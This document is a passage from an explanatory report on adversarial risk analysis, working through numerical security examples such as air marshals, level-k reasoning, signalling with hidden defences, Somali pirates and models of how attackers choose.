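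The simulation draws a set of these values 10,000 times and checks each time whether a defender who held them would use marshals. The imagined defender uses marshals in about two-thirds of the draws. The real defender is not sure that the attacker would arrive at this figure, so she represents her uncertainty with a beta distribution around it, a standard choice for an unknown proportion. A second round of 10,000 draws combines this distribution with the attacker's values and chances of success, and he attempts a hijacking in 84% of them.

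The average Class II attacker does not attack. He thinks that marshals are probably aboard and that he would have little chance against them, and he has more to lose by trying. Combining the classes gives a forecast attack probability of 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. The defender's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without, so she should use them.

If *p* is the probability of an attempt, her expected utility is 80 − 8*p* with marshals and 100 − 72*p* without them. Marshals are better whenever *p* exceeds 20/64, or about 0.31, so the forecast of 0.75 could be far too high without changing the advice.

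The nested beliefs do not matter here. Replacing the uniform distribution at the bottom with 0 or 1 only moves the probability that the Class I attacker assigns to meeting marshals between 0.5 and about 0.8. Even if he were certain of meeting them, he would still attack with probability about 0.6, because he thinks he might have up to an even chance against them and staying at home is worth little to him. Since the attacker is Class I with probability 0.8, the overall probability of an attack is at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even if Class II never attacks. The defender could therefore have skipped the lower levels and spent her time on the costs of marshals and the attacker's aims.

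The nested beliefs would matter if marshals were more expensive. If the defender's utility with marshals and no successful hijacking were 60 instead of 80, marshals would be worth using only if *p* exceeded 0.61. The forecast of 0.75 would still favour them, but if Class I attackers were certain of meeting marshals, the forecast would fall to 0.56 and she should not use them. She can tell whether the nested beliefs matter by calculating the threshold first.

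### How many steps people take

*Level-k reasoning* describes players by how far they follow such a chain. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, and so on. The Class II attacker is at level 1, because he takes the chance of marshals as given. The Class I attacker is at level 2, because he replies to a defender who replies to an attacker who acts at random.

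In the two-site problem, suppose that a level-0 attacker strikes the site he values most.

| Attacker's level | What he expects her to protect | What he attacks | Her best reply | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He doesn't consider it | Monument | Monument | 12 |
| 2 | Monument | Waterworks with probability 0.375, otherwise monument | Waterworks | 45 |
| 4 | Waterworks | Monument | Monument | 12 |

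*Auctions (2015)*, a chapter of the book by Banks, Rios and Rios Insua, advises a player to think exactly one level above her opponent, because if she goes further she solves the wrong problem. A defender who mistakes a level-0 attacker for a level-2 attacker protects the waterworks and has an expected loss of 48 instead of 12.

The defender will rarely know the attacker's level, so the chapter recommends giving each level a probability and averaging the forecasts. If level 2 has probability *w* and levels 0 and 4 share the rest, she should protect the monument unless *w* is above about 0.62. She can use this threshold without knowing *w* precisely.

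The best defence against a mix of attacker types may not be the best against any one of them. *Interdicting Attack Plans with Boundedly Rational Players and Multiple Attackers* (DuBois, Peper and Albert, 2023) gives an example in which thieves want to steal a server. They can take one of two paths, which succeed with probabilities 0.102 and 0.09 if the defender does nothing, and she can afford one of three security controls. An opportunist takes the easier path, and the third control works best against him. A slightly more strategic thief expects that control and takes the other path, where the second control works best. If three-quarters of the thieves are opportunists and one quarter are strategic, the defender should choose the first control, which gives some protection against both.

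The evidence on depth of reasoning comes mostly from laboratory games. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the model in the mid-1990s from experiments with simple games. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, players chose numbers from 0 to 100, and the winner was the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others work that out, the best choice is about 22. The only equilibrium is 0. In the first round, choices clustered around 33 and 22, and few were near 0. Banks and colleagues, citing Stahl and Wilson, report that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. DuBois and colleagues cite a 2012 study as finding that most people stop at level 2 or 3.

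This is a reason for a defender to put little weight on very deep reasoning, but it is not strong evidence about terrorists or professional criminals. The players in these experiments were mostly students with a few minutes to think and little at stake. An organised group can spend months on a plan and discuss it with people who have tried before. Experience matters too. Nagel's players moved towards 0 when they repeated the game.

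The levels also depend on what a level-0 player does, which the analyst has to guess. Suppose the level-0 attacker in the two-site problem chooses by tossing a coin. The level-1 defender would then expect to lose 44 if she protected the waterworks and 86 if she protected the monument, so she would protect the waterworks, and every later row of the table would reverse. The level-2 attacker would strike the monument, and the level-4 attacker would sometimes strike the waterworks. Evidence that people take two steps of reasoning is therefore of limited use to a defender who doesn't know what the level-0 player does.

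### Mirror equilibrium

A *mirror equilibrium* needs no bottom level. The defender puts one distribution on the attacker's payoffs and another on what he believes hers to be. She then looks for an attack forecast that satisfies two conditions together:

- each version of her that he may have in mind chooses the best protection against that forecast;
- the forecast is the average, over her uncertainty about him, of his best attacks against those choices.

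Once she has the forecast, she sets aside the imagined game and uses her true payoffs to choose the best protection against the forecast. The conditions resemble those for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but all the distributions are hers, and she doesn't assume that he knows them. Shouqiang Wang proved that such a forecast always exists when she considers finitely many possibilities for the payoffs.

In the two-site problem, suppose the attacker knows the defender's losses. If the forecast probability of an attack on the waterworks were below 3/13 (about 0.23), she would certainly protect the monument, and he would attack the waterworks more often than that. If it were above 3/13, she would certainly protect the waterworks, and he would never attack there. The mirror equilibrium is therefore at 3/13, where both protections are equally good for her. The attacker expects her to protect the monument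 with probability 16/17, and attacks the waterworks if *v* is above 30.8.

At this forecast, she expects to lose 46.2 whichever site she protects, so the calculation favors neither. It favors one only if her real losses differ from what he thinks they are. Suppose she would lose 200 if the waterworks fell, but he believes she would lose 150. He then expects her to be less inclined to protect the waterworks, so the forecast of an attack there rises to 0.29. She should protect the waterworks, because she then expects to lose 45.7, compared with 54.3 if she protects the monument. If he believes she would lose 250, the forecast falls to 0.19 and she should protect the monument.

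A defender would do much better if she could commit to choosing at random, with fixed probabilities, which site to protect. If she promised to protect the monument with probability 6/7 and the attacker believed her, no attacker she thinks possible would prefer the waterworks, and her expected loss would be 17.1. In the mirror equilibrium, the attacker expects her to break any such promise whenever doing so would lower her expected loss.

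Wang compares the method with game theory in an example where a convoy takes one of two routes and insurgents ambush one of them. The commander assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three possible combinations of payoffs. The mirror equilibrium gives the first route a 0.300 probability of ambush. A Nash equilibrium calculated from the average payoffs gives 0.302, and the Bayes-Nash equilibrium gives 0.301 on average. The methods make different assumptions about what each side knows, but the differences between their results here would hardly matter to a commander.

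To find the forecast in larger problems, Wang starts with any guess and adjusts it over many rounds. Each round draws many possible pairs of payoffs, finds the best reply for each side in turn, and moves the guess a little towards the average of the attacker's replies. One road network with six junctions and one bomb took about 3,600 rounds. The forecast gives probabilities of 0.43 and 0.32 to the two junctions that every route crosses. Nothing in the set-up distinguishes these two junctions, so the gap probably comes from how the program settles ties. The procedure worked in Wang's trials, but there is no general proof that it converges, and the computing time grew exponentially with the size of the network.

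Wang and Banks published the convoy application in *Network routing for insurgency* (2011). Fifteen years later, *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) returned to convoys and replaced the mirror equilibrium with level-k reasoning. In it, a commander crosses a grid of streets, choosing one junction at a time. Each new junction brings her a gain and each street a loss, but she doesn't know the amounts in advance. The insurgent leader does know them, and at every step he can cut the gain at one neighbouring junction by 30%. A level-0 leader cuts the largest gain. A level-1 leader usually cuts the second largest, because he expects her to avoid the junction with the largest.

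The commander starts with a uniform prior over the probability that her opponent is at level 0. If the gain at a junction is lower than she expected, he may have reduced it, so she judges which type of opponent would have chosen that junction and revises the probability. She learns slowly if her estimates of the gains are poor, because a low gain may only mean that she was too optimistic. In one example, she collects a net 56.6 when there is no opponent. When there is one, she collects 29.6 if she ignores him and 41.2 if she takes him into account.

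## Protections that reveal secrets and protections revised after the attack

A defender who strengthens one wall of a building may show the attacker which wall was weak. So far the attacker has either seen the defender's protection or had to guess it, but he has never treated it as evidence about something else. He can do so when she has *private information*, meaning something relevant that she knows and he doesn't, such as the condition of each site.

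### What a guard can give away

Suppose a defender has one guard for two equally valuable sites, one weak and one strong. The defender knows which is which, but the attacker thinks each site is equally likely to be the weak one. An attack on the weak site succeeds with probability 0.9 if the site is unguarded and 0.6 if it is guarded. For the strong site, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. The attacker sees where the guard is and then chooses a site.

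Let *t* be the probability, in the attacker's opinion, that a defender in her position would guard the weak site. He started with even odds, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, *t* is also his probability that the guarded site is the weak one. He expects an attack there to succeed with probability 0.6*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*), and an attack on the other site with probability 0.4*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*). He therefore attacks the guarded site if *t* is above 7/9, or about 0.78. The true probabilities of success are:

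| | He attacks the unguarded site (*t* below 0.78) | He attacks the guarded site (*t* above 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| She guards the weak site | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| She guards the sound site | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The defender should guard the weak site unless she thinks the probability that the attacker will attack the guarded site is more than 5/9, or about 0.56. If she thinks he is that likely to take a guard as a sign of weakness, she should guard the other site as a decoy.

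Rios and Rios Insua set out the general method. Let *z* stand for the defender's private information. The attacker starts with probabilities p_A(z) for it, and has a view, p_A(d|z), of which protection she would choose in each case. When he sees *d*, he updates:

p_A(z|d) ∝ p_A(z) p_A(d|z),

where ∝ means that he rescales the products so that they add up to 1. He then picks the attack with the largest Σ_z ψ_A(d, a, z) p_A(z|d).

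The defender still forecasts the attack by simulation, but each attacker she draws now also has a prior over her secret, *z*, and a view of how she chooses protections. He updates his beliefs about *z* after seeing her protection, then chooses his attack. For a given protection, her forecast doesn't depend on the true *z*, because the attacker can't see it. Her expected utility does depend on it, so she uses the true *z* when she picks the best protection.

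The hardest part for the defender to assess is p_A(d|z), the attacker's probability that she chooses protection d if her secret is z. She has to imagine him solving her decision problem for every secret she might have, so she must guess what attack he thinks she expects. This is the same chain of nested beliefs as with hidden protections, and she ends it by the same rule.

### Moving resources between two sites

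Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to a defender who has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. She can move a share *d* of the total from site 1 to site 2, or the other way if *d* is negative. The attacker sees the move but doesn't know the original division. He attacks one site, and the attack fails with a probability equal to the share of resources there. Each side cares only about whether the attack succeeds. If *q* is the forecast probability that he attacks site 1, the attack fails with probability

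(0.5 − *d*)*q* + (0.5 + *d*)(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + *d*(1 − 2*q*).

A move therefore helps only if he is more likely than not to attack the site that gains from it.

The attacker strikes site 1 if, after seeing the move, he expects it to hold less than half of the resources. The defender makes three assumptions about how he forms that expectation:

- He probably overestimates site 1. His prior for its original share has a mean somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, when the true share is 0.5.
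- He thinks that she expects him to attack whichever site he believes is weaker after the move, without learning anything from the move itself. This is a rule of thumb that ends the chain of nested beliefs.
- He thinks that she overestimates his estimate of site 1's share, typically by 0.1 to 0.2.

The simulation draws 5,000 attackers, and each learns what a move implies from 5,000 imagined defenders. The best move is to shift 15% to site 2.

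| Move | Share at site 1 | Share at site 2 | Forecast of an attack on site 1 | Probability that the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to site 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | Makes no difference | 0.50 |
| 15% to site 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

When the defender moves resources from site 1 to site 2, the attacker infers that she had plenty at site 1, which fits what he already believed. He still thinks site 2 is weaker and attacks it just after she has strengthened it. If she moves much more than 15%, his estimate of site 1's original share doesn't rise enough to make up for what she has taken away, so he concludes that site 1 is now weaker, and the forecast probability of an attack there rises steeply.

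The smaller peak at −0.15 comes from a different inference by the attacker. He believes the defender would move 15% to site 1 only if it originally held less than about 41%. Seeing the move, he lowers his estimate of the original share, and if that estimate falls below 35%, he thinks site 1 is still the weaker site and attacks it. The defender gives this attack a probability of only 0.59 because the inference contradicts his prior, so she gains little.

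Both peaks depend on the attacker learning from what he sees. If he kept his prior whatever the defender did, he would attack site 1 after a 15% move whenever the mean of his prior was below 0.65. That happens in half the draws, so the move would gain her nothing. Her best move would be 7.5%, the attack would fail with probability 0.54, and there would be no peak on the other side.

She also relies on the attacker not knowing how she divided the resources. If an informant has told him, he attacks site 1 after the 15% move, and the attack fails with probability only 0.35. The move is worth making if she thinks the probability of such a leak is below about 0.47.

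### The equilibrium treatment

Game theorists call this a *signalling game*. The attacker's prior must be common knowledge, and he must be right about what each type of defender does. In the guard example, he can't be certain in equilibrium that she guards the weak site, because he would then attack the guarded site and she would do better guarding the sound one. Instead she guards the weak site with probability 7/9, he attacks the guarded site with probability 5/9, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.51. An ARA defender who is sure that he takes a guard as a sign of weakness would guard the sound site and expect the attack to succeed with probability 0.2, but the probability is 0.9 if she has misjudged him.

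Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied the general dilemma that spending more on a weak site reduces the loss from an attack there but may also attract one. He found that if weaker sites are no easier to protect at the margin, the defender generally does best to allocate her resources in the same way however vulnerable the sites are. If they are easier to protect, she may do better to reinforce them and accept what this reveals. The guard example falls under the second case, because the guard cuts an attack's probability of success by 0.3 at the weak site and by 0.2 at the sound one.

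Private information also weakens the case for publishing defences. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, found that a defender may strictly prefer hiding or misreporting her allocation to disclosing it truthfully if the attacker is unsure what type of defender she is. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, extended this to repeated attacks. In their numerical examples, some defenders hide or misreport their defences even when telling the truth costs no more, either to resemble defenders who make less attractive targets or to stand apart from more attractive ones. If the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defence was in the last, a deception works only once.

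### Recent findings on hiding protections

How much a defender gains by hiding a protection depends on what the attacker does without the information. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026), an intruder can reach a target by two short routes, each with a 0.80 chance of success, or by a long one with a 0.35 chance. The defender can guard one of four junctions. If the intruder sees which one, he takes an unguarded short route and keeps his 0.80 chance. If he thinks all four are equally likely, he expects a 0.60 chance on a short route, the figure Kouam and Rass use for their comparison. The defender can cut his chance further, to 0.40, by guarding one of the short routes if he is equally likely to take either.

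Decoys can help a defender even when the attacker knows that she may use them. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) modelled an attacker who crosses a small grid towards one of two sites while the defender reinforces one site at each step. Only she knows which site is the real asset, and he initially gives the two sites probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 of being real. In equilibrium she sometimes reinforces the wrong site. If she first reinforces the unlikely site, his probability for it rises from 0.2 to 0.53, and when he reaches the junction where the paths divide he has no reason to prefer either. Her average score is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if he knows the real asset from the start.

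Pan and colleagues also tested other strategies, including one in which the defender reinforces the real asset throughout. She scores −16 if she correctly forecasts that the attacker will ignore her moves and go straight for the more likely site, but −20.6 if he reads her moves. Compared with the equilibrium score, she gains 0.68 in the first case and loses 3.92 in the second, so she needs to be at least 85% sure that he will ignore her moves.

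Secrecy can also drive away people who would have helped. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers choosing which computer systems to search for flaws. Some would report a flaw and others would exploit it, and those who would exploit it usually have more to gain. A closed system takes more effort to examine, so it attracts mainly hackers who expect a large reward. When there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result requires that some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without effort, and it hardly applies to a harbour, where strangers don't look for weak points in order to fix them.

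A defender can sometimes gain by fixing in advance how her visible moves will depend on her secret. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) considers a state that may or may not be willing to fight. Such a state normally shows resolve through military exercises or other acts costly enough that an irresolute state would not copy them. If it commits to a rule for signalling before it learns its own resolve, perhaps by law or through an automated system, the acts need only be recognisable, so the least costly ones are enough. The state remains free to fight or back down, and war is no more likely than with ordinary costly signals. In the guard example, the defender would gain nothing from such a commitment, because the best odds she could promise are the 7/9 she already uses in equilibrium.

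### When the defender acts again after the attack

Defenders also repair, rescue and negotiate. In the *sequential defend-attack-defend problem*, the defender chooses a protection d₁, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack *a*, and after the outcome *s* she chooses a response d₂. She solves the problem backwards:

1. For every protection and outcome, she finds the response d₂*(d₁, s) with the largest utility u_D(d₁, s, d₂).
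2. She works out her expected utility for each protection and attack, assuming that she will respond in that way: ψ_D(d₁, a) = Σₛ u_D(d₁, s, d₂*(d₁, s)) p_D(s|d₁, a).
3. She averages these over her attack forecast and picks the best protection, as in the sequential defend-attack problem.

The defender forecasts the attack by simulating the attacker's problem as before, except that he must now predict her response. She knows how she would respond, but his attack depends on how he expects her to respond, so each simulated attacker also needs probabilities p_A(d₂|d₁, a, s) for her response. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) uses the same sequence for computer systems, where the defender installs controls, the attacker observes them, and the defender recovers from any successful attack.

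### Somali pirates

*Adversarial Risk Analysis: The Somali Pirates Case* (2012), by Juan Carlos Sevillano, Rios Insua and colleagues, applies this to piracy. It advises the owner of a Spanish tuna-fishing ship worth €7 million that has to pass the Somali coast. She can do nothing, hire one armed guard, hire two with better equipment, or sail round the Cape of Good Hope. The pirates, who use observers and informers to pick their targets, see her choice. If they seize the ship, she can abandon it, pay a ransom of €2.3 million or call in the navy.

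The analysis values a life at €2.04 million. It assumes that if the pirates take the ship, any guards die, and that four of the crew would die if the defender abandoned the ship and two in a naval rescue. Under these assumptions, paying the pirates is always the cheapest response. With no guards aboard, for example, paying costs the defender €2.3 million, compared with €4.28 million for the rescue and €15.16 million for abandoning the ship.

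The owner is less certain about the pirates' side of the problem. An attack costs them €30,000, and they value a ship they keep at €1 million and a pirate's life at €250,000. Two pirates die if the crew repels them and five if the navy comes. The owner believes they like risk but doesn't know how much, so she draws their degree of risk-seeking from a wide range. She thinks they share her estimates of success on average and expect a tougher response from a better-defended ship. If there are no guards, they consider all three responses equally likely. If there are two, they put the chance of a navy response at about 90%. They can also attack any of three similar ships, about which she assumes very little.

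A simulation with 1,000 draws gave the attack forecasts below. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Defence | Cost of the defence | Chance that an attack succeeds | Cost if it succeeds and she pays | Attack forecast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | €2.30 million | 0.1931 | €178,000 |
| One guard | €50,000 | 0.10 | €4.39 million | 0.0181 | €58,000 |
| Two guards | €150,000 | 0.05 | €6.53 million | 0.0002 | €150,000 |
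| Cape route | €500,000 | None | None | None | €500,000 |

The owner is risk-averse, with utility −exp(*c* × cost in millions of euros). For *c* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4, she should hire one guard and pay the ransom if the pirates take the ship. For *c* = 2, she should go round the Cape. At that level she is so cautious that she would pay €1.28 million for certain to avoid the one-guard plan, which costs €58,000 on average, and would rather sail with no guard than with one, because the guard might die.

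Much of the forecast depends on the pirates' fear of the navy, although the owner intends to pay. If they knew she would pay, the same assumptions would give attack probabilities of roughly 0.7 with no guard, 0.1 with one and 0.03 with two. One guard would still be the cheapest choice, at about €95,000, so her decision doesn't depend much on how well the pirates can predict her response.

The number of other ships the pirates could attack matters more. The journalist Scott Carney estimated from past attacks that the probability of an attack was 0.005. At that rate, the expected loss for an unprotected ship would be less than €5,000, far less than a guard costs. Sevillano and his co-authors object that the historical figure ignores how attractive a particular ship is to the pirates. The criticism is fair, but their own figure of 0.1931 is nearly forty times higher largely because they give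 the pirates only four ships to choose from, a number picked for illustration. An owner who wants only to minimise her expected cost should hire the guard if the forecast for an unprotected ship is above about 0.06. On the same assumptions about the pirates, the forecast falls below that once they have about eight ships to choose from.

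## Deciding how the attacker decides

The Somali pirates compare four ships and attack the one with the highest expected utility for them. Almost every attacker so far in this report has chosen this way, and the defender has been unsure only about the attacker's values and beliefs. But an attacker may follow some other rule, and a defender who is wrong about the rule will forecast badly even if she has the attacker's values exactly right.

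Rios and Rios Insua defend the usual assumption that attackers maximise expected utility by citing research on terrorists, who tend to use their limited resources where an attack is likely to succeed and do serious damage. This is evidence that attackers don't pick targets blindly, but it is weaker evidence that they maximise expected utility, because most of the rules below also favour attacks with good prospects.

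### Habit

The simplest attacker takes no account of the defender and has fixed tendencies, which she can estimate from what he has done before. For this case Banks and colleagues use the *Dirichlet-multinomial* formula:

π_D(aᵢ) = (αᵢ + xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (αⱼ + xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the number of times the attacker has used attack *i*, and αᵢ is a positive number that the defender picks in advance. This second number works like a count of imaginary earlier attacks, so large values make her slow to change her mind.

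In a version of the waterworks and monument example where the attacker can't see the protection, the defender sets α at 1 for the waterworks and 3 for the monument. The record contains one attack on the waterworks and five on the monument, so her forecast for the waterworks is (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.2. This is below 3/13 (about 0.23), the point at which her best choice changes, so she protects the monument. One more attack on the waterworks would raise the forecast to 3/11 (about 0.27), and she should then protect the waterworks.

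Six attacks are little evidence, and they also reflect whatever protections the attacker saw or suspected at the time. If he now watches the defender's protections, she needs a separate count of his past choices for each one. Otherwise she repeats the event trees' mistake of ignoring how his choice depends on her defences. Game theorists use a similar rule in *fictitious play*, where each player responds to how often the others have made each choice in the past. Under suitable conditions, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, but only as the number of rounds grows without limit.

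### Equilibrium seeking and prospect theory

An attacker may look for an equilibrium, as a game theorist would. To predict what such an attacker will do, the defender draws many possible sets of payoffs for both sides, as the attacker might see them, solves each game, and counts how often the attacker chooses each attack. In the lecture slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, the statistician Fabrizio Ruggeri advises giving each equilibrium equal weight when a game has several.

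In the two-site problem, suppose the attacker thinks that both sides know the defender's losses and *v*, the value he places on the waterworks. If *v* is below 25, the monument is his better target whatever she does. If *v* is above 25, he attacks the waterworks in equilibrium with probability 3/13, which makes her indifferent about which site to protect. She thinks *v* is above 25 with probability 0.375, so her probability of an attack on the waterworks is 0.375 × 3/13, or about 0.09. She protects the monument and expects to lose 24.8. She doesn't play her own equilibrium strategy, because she doesn't actually know *v*.

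*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes people who judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose an attack gives the attacker a 0.4 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.6 chance of losing 50. Its average value is 10, so he attacks if he cares only about averages. If he counts losses double, the attack is worth 40 − 60 = −20 to him, so he does not attack.

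Changing the reference point can reverse this. If his group is in decline and he sees doing nothing as a loss of 100, a successful attack brings him back to zero and a failed one leaves him at −150. With losses doubled, doing nothing is worth −200 and attacking, with a 0.6 chance of failure, is worth 0.6 × −300 = −180, so he attacks. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, name prospect theory as an alternative to their own model, but note that it needs more data about terrorists' preferences among both gains and losses.

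### What each rule asks of the defender

Banks and colleagues tabulate the judgements each rule requires. Every analysis includes the defender's own utilities and outcome probabilities, and the other judgements depend on the rule.

| Attacker's rule | What else she must assess | Quantities in all |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The attack forecast itself | 3 |
| Expected utility, with the protection hidden | His utilities, his probabilities and his forecast of her choice | 5 |
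| Equilibrium seeking | His utilities, his probabilities, and what he takes her utilities and probabilities to be | 6 |

If the attacker sees the protection, he doesn't need to forecast the defender's choice, and the number in the second row falls to four. Prospect theory would add his reference point, the extra weight he gives to losses, and how he distorts probabilities.

The counts are a poor guide to difficulty because each quantity is a set of numbers, one for every combination of protection, attack and sometimes outcome. The habit rule looks easiest only because it combines everything into one forecast, which the defender found hard to judge in the first place.

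### Probabilities in proportion to utility

Paté-Cornell and Guikema wanted to rank threats to the United States after September 11, 2001. For each terrorist group, American analysts estimate the expected utility ψ of each type of attack, using the group's own view of its chances and aims. The probability of attack *i*, if the group attacks at all, is then

p(i) = ψ(i) ÷ Σⱼ ψ(j).

Their illustration has a foreign and a domestic group. With invented figures, it gives the following for the foreign one:

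| Type of attack | Expected utility to the group | Forecast if it attacks | Expected harm to the US, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | 0.27 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Dirty bomb | 5.6 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Smallpox | 8.3 | 0.31 | 8.6 |
| Repeated conventional attacks on cities | 12.2 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

The warhead ranks first by expected harm because its forecast probability of 0.01 is multiplied by an enormous loss. If the analysts had treated the utilities as exact, they would have forecast with certainty that both groups would choose conventional attacks, and the other three rows would have shown no expected harm.

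Rios and Rios Insua object that a maximiser always takes the best option. Paté-Cornell and Guikema had anticipated this. They wrote that if the United States knew a group's utilities for certain, the group's best option should get probability one, and that their rule partly reflects American uncertainty. But the formula does not measure that uncertainty, so the forecast is the same whether the analysts have an informant inside the group or are guessing.

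The proportional rule's probabilities also depend on where the utility scale starts, which is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every utility leaves preferences unchanged. If two attacks have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the preferred attack gets a probability of 0.60, but adding 1 to each utility reduces it to 1.6 ÷ 3, or 0.53. Ruggeri classes an attacker who follows this rule as non-strategic, the same category as hurricanes. This is a little harsh, since a countermeasure that lowers the attacker's estimate of its chance of success does change the forecast.

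### From the defender's errors to a forecast

Modeling the defender's uncertainty explicitly gives a better formula. Let ψ(a) be her estimate of the attacker's expected utility for attack *a*, and suppose the true value is ψ(a) + ε(a)/λ. The errors ε(a) are independent draws from the standard *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve in which an error is below *x* with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). The attacker knows the true values and always chooses the attack with the highest one. Three steps give the probability that the attacker chooses *a*.

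1. Suppose the error for *a* is *x*. A rival attack *b* is worse if its own error is below x + λ(ψ(a) − ψ(b)), which has probability exp(−e⁻ˣ · exp(−λ(ψ(a) − ψ(b)))).
2. The errors are independent, so she multiplies these probabilities over all the rivals, and then by the density of *x*, which is e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ). The product is e⁻ˣ exp(−S e⁻ˣ), where S is the sum of exp(−λ(ψ(a) − ψ(b))) over every attack *b*, including *a* itself.
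3. Adding up over all values of *x* gives 1/S, which is the same as

   p(a) = exp(λψ(a)) ÷ Σ_b exp(λψ(b)).

This is the *logit* rule. λ measures how good her information is, because the standard deviation of her errors is about 1.28/λ. At λ = 5 it is 0.26, more than the gap between 0.6 and 0.4, so she can't be confident which attack he prefers. If better intelligence cut the standard deviation to 0.1, the favourite's probability would rise to 0.93.

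| Forecast for the favourite | Exact maximisation | Logit, λ = 5 | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| The same, with 1 added to each | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Utilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The derivation answers the objection because it assumes that the attacker always takes his best option, yet the forecast is still spread out. It also partly justifies the proportional rule. If the attacker's true utility is the defender's estimate multiplied by the exponential of a Gumbel error, the same steps lead to probabilities proportional to the estimates. But such errors leave nearly a one-in-ten chance that the true utility is more than ten times her estimate, and they stay that large however much she learns, so the proportional rule suits a defender who knows almost nothing.

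The Gumbel shape matters little, since normal errors of the same size would give the favourite 0.71 instead of 0.73. The assumption that errors are independent matters more, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the third attack is the same as the second, but with a car instead of a truck. The defender has learned nothing about the favourite, yet its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.58, because the formula treats her errors about the car and the truck as unrelated. The Monte Carlo procedure avoids this problem because she draws the value of the building once and uses it for both vehicles. The logit rule is a shortcut for cases where her errors about different attacks are independent.

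*Noisy choice* leads to the same formula from a different assumption. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024), a game-theoretic paper, attributes the errors to the players themselves, so λ measures how rational the attacker is. When λ is near zero, he picks attacks with nearly equal probability, and as λ grows, he comes closer to always choosing the best one.

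The two accounts give the same forecast for a single attack but different forecasts for the next one. Suppose the attacker chooses the option that the defender rated at 0.4. If the errors were hers, she has learned that he prefers it, and he will choose it again as long as nothing changes. If the errors were his, the probability that he chooses it again is still 0.27.

### Several rules at once

A defender who can't settle on one rule can give each a weight. If rule *m* has weight wₘ and leads to the forecast πₘ(a), her overall forecast is

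π_D(a) = Σₘ wₘ πₘ(a).

Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to seek a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, be at level 0 or be at level 1. The air-marshal case similarly mixed two classes of hijacker, although both maximised expected utility.

Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016), in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, also revise the weights as attacks occur. After an attack *a*, Bayes' rule makes each new weight proportional to wₘ πₘ(a), so rules that gave the attack a high probability gain. In the two-site problem, with the protection hidden, one attack on the waterworks has this effect:

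| Rule | Forecast of an attack on the waterworks | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Equilibrium seeking | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Expected utility, sure that she protects the monument | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Before the attack, the average forecast is 0.22, just under the threshold of 0.23, so the defender protects the monument. The attack changes the weights and raises the habit forecast to 0.27. If the next attacker is a different group with its own value of *v*, the average forecast is now 0.31 and the defender should protect the waterworks. If the same group attacks again, the defender can infer from its first choice that *v* is above 25 unless the group acts from habit, and the forecast is 0.68.

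She would have learned much less from an attack on the monument, since all three rules predict one. The weights would have moved only to 0.34, 0.39 and 0.27. Serious attacks are rare, so a defender may wait years for one that helps distinguish between the rules. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest reading the revised weights as a measure of each rule's validity, but the weights only compare the rules on the list. If the attacker follows none of them, the weight still shifts toward whichever is least wrong.

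The starting weights may be hard to justify. Bier and Cox (2017), in *Coping with Uncertainty in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, cite whether terrorist groups look for the best plan or *satisfice* (settle for one that is good enough) as a case of "deep uncertainty". Experts have no agreed probabilities for such questions. The defender can still work out how much the weights matter. She should protect the monument unless the third rule has a weight above about 0.38, assuming habit and equilibrium seeking share the rest equally.

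### Several attackers

Most defenders face more than one opponent, and the opponents may make decisions in different ways. The thieves in the 2023 model by DuBois, Peper and Albert differ in how far they reason. The convoy commander in the 2026 model revises her estimate of the insurgent's level of reasoning as she drives. ARA is also used outside security. In *Personalized Pricing Decisions Through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, García Rasines, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) use it to advise a firm that must set a price for one customer without knowing what its rivals will charge.

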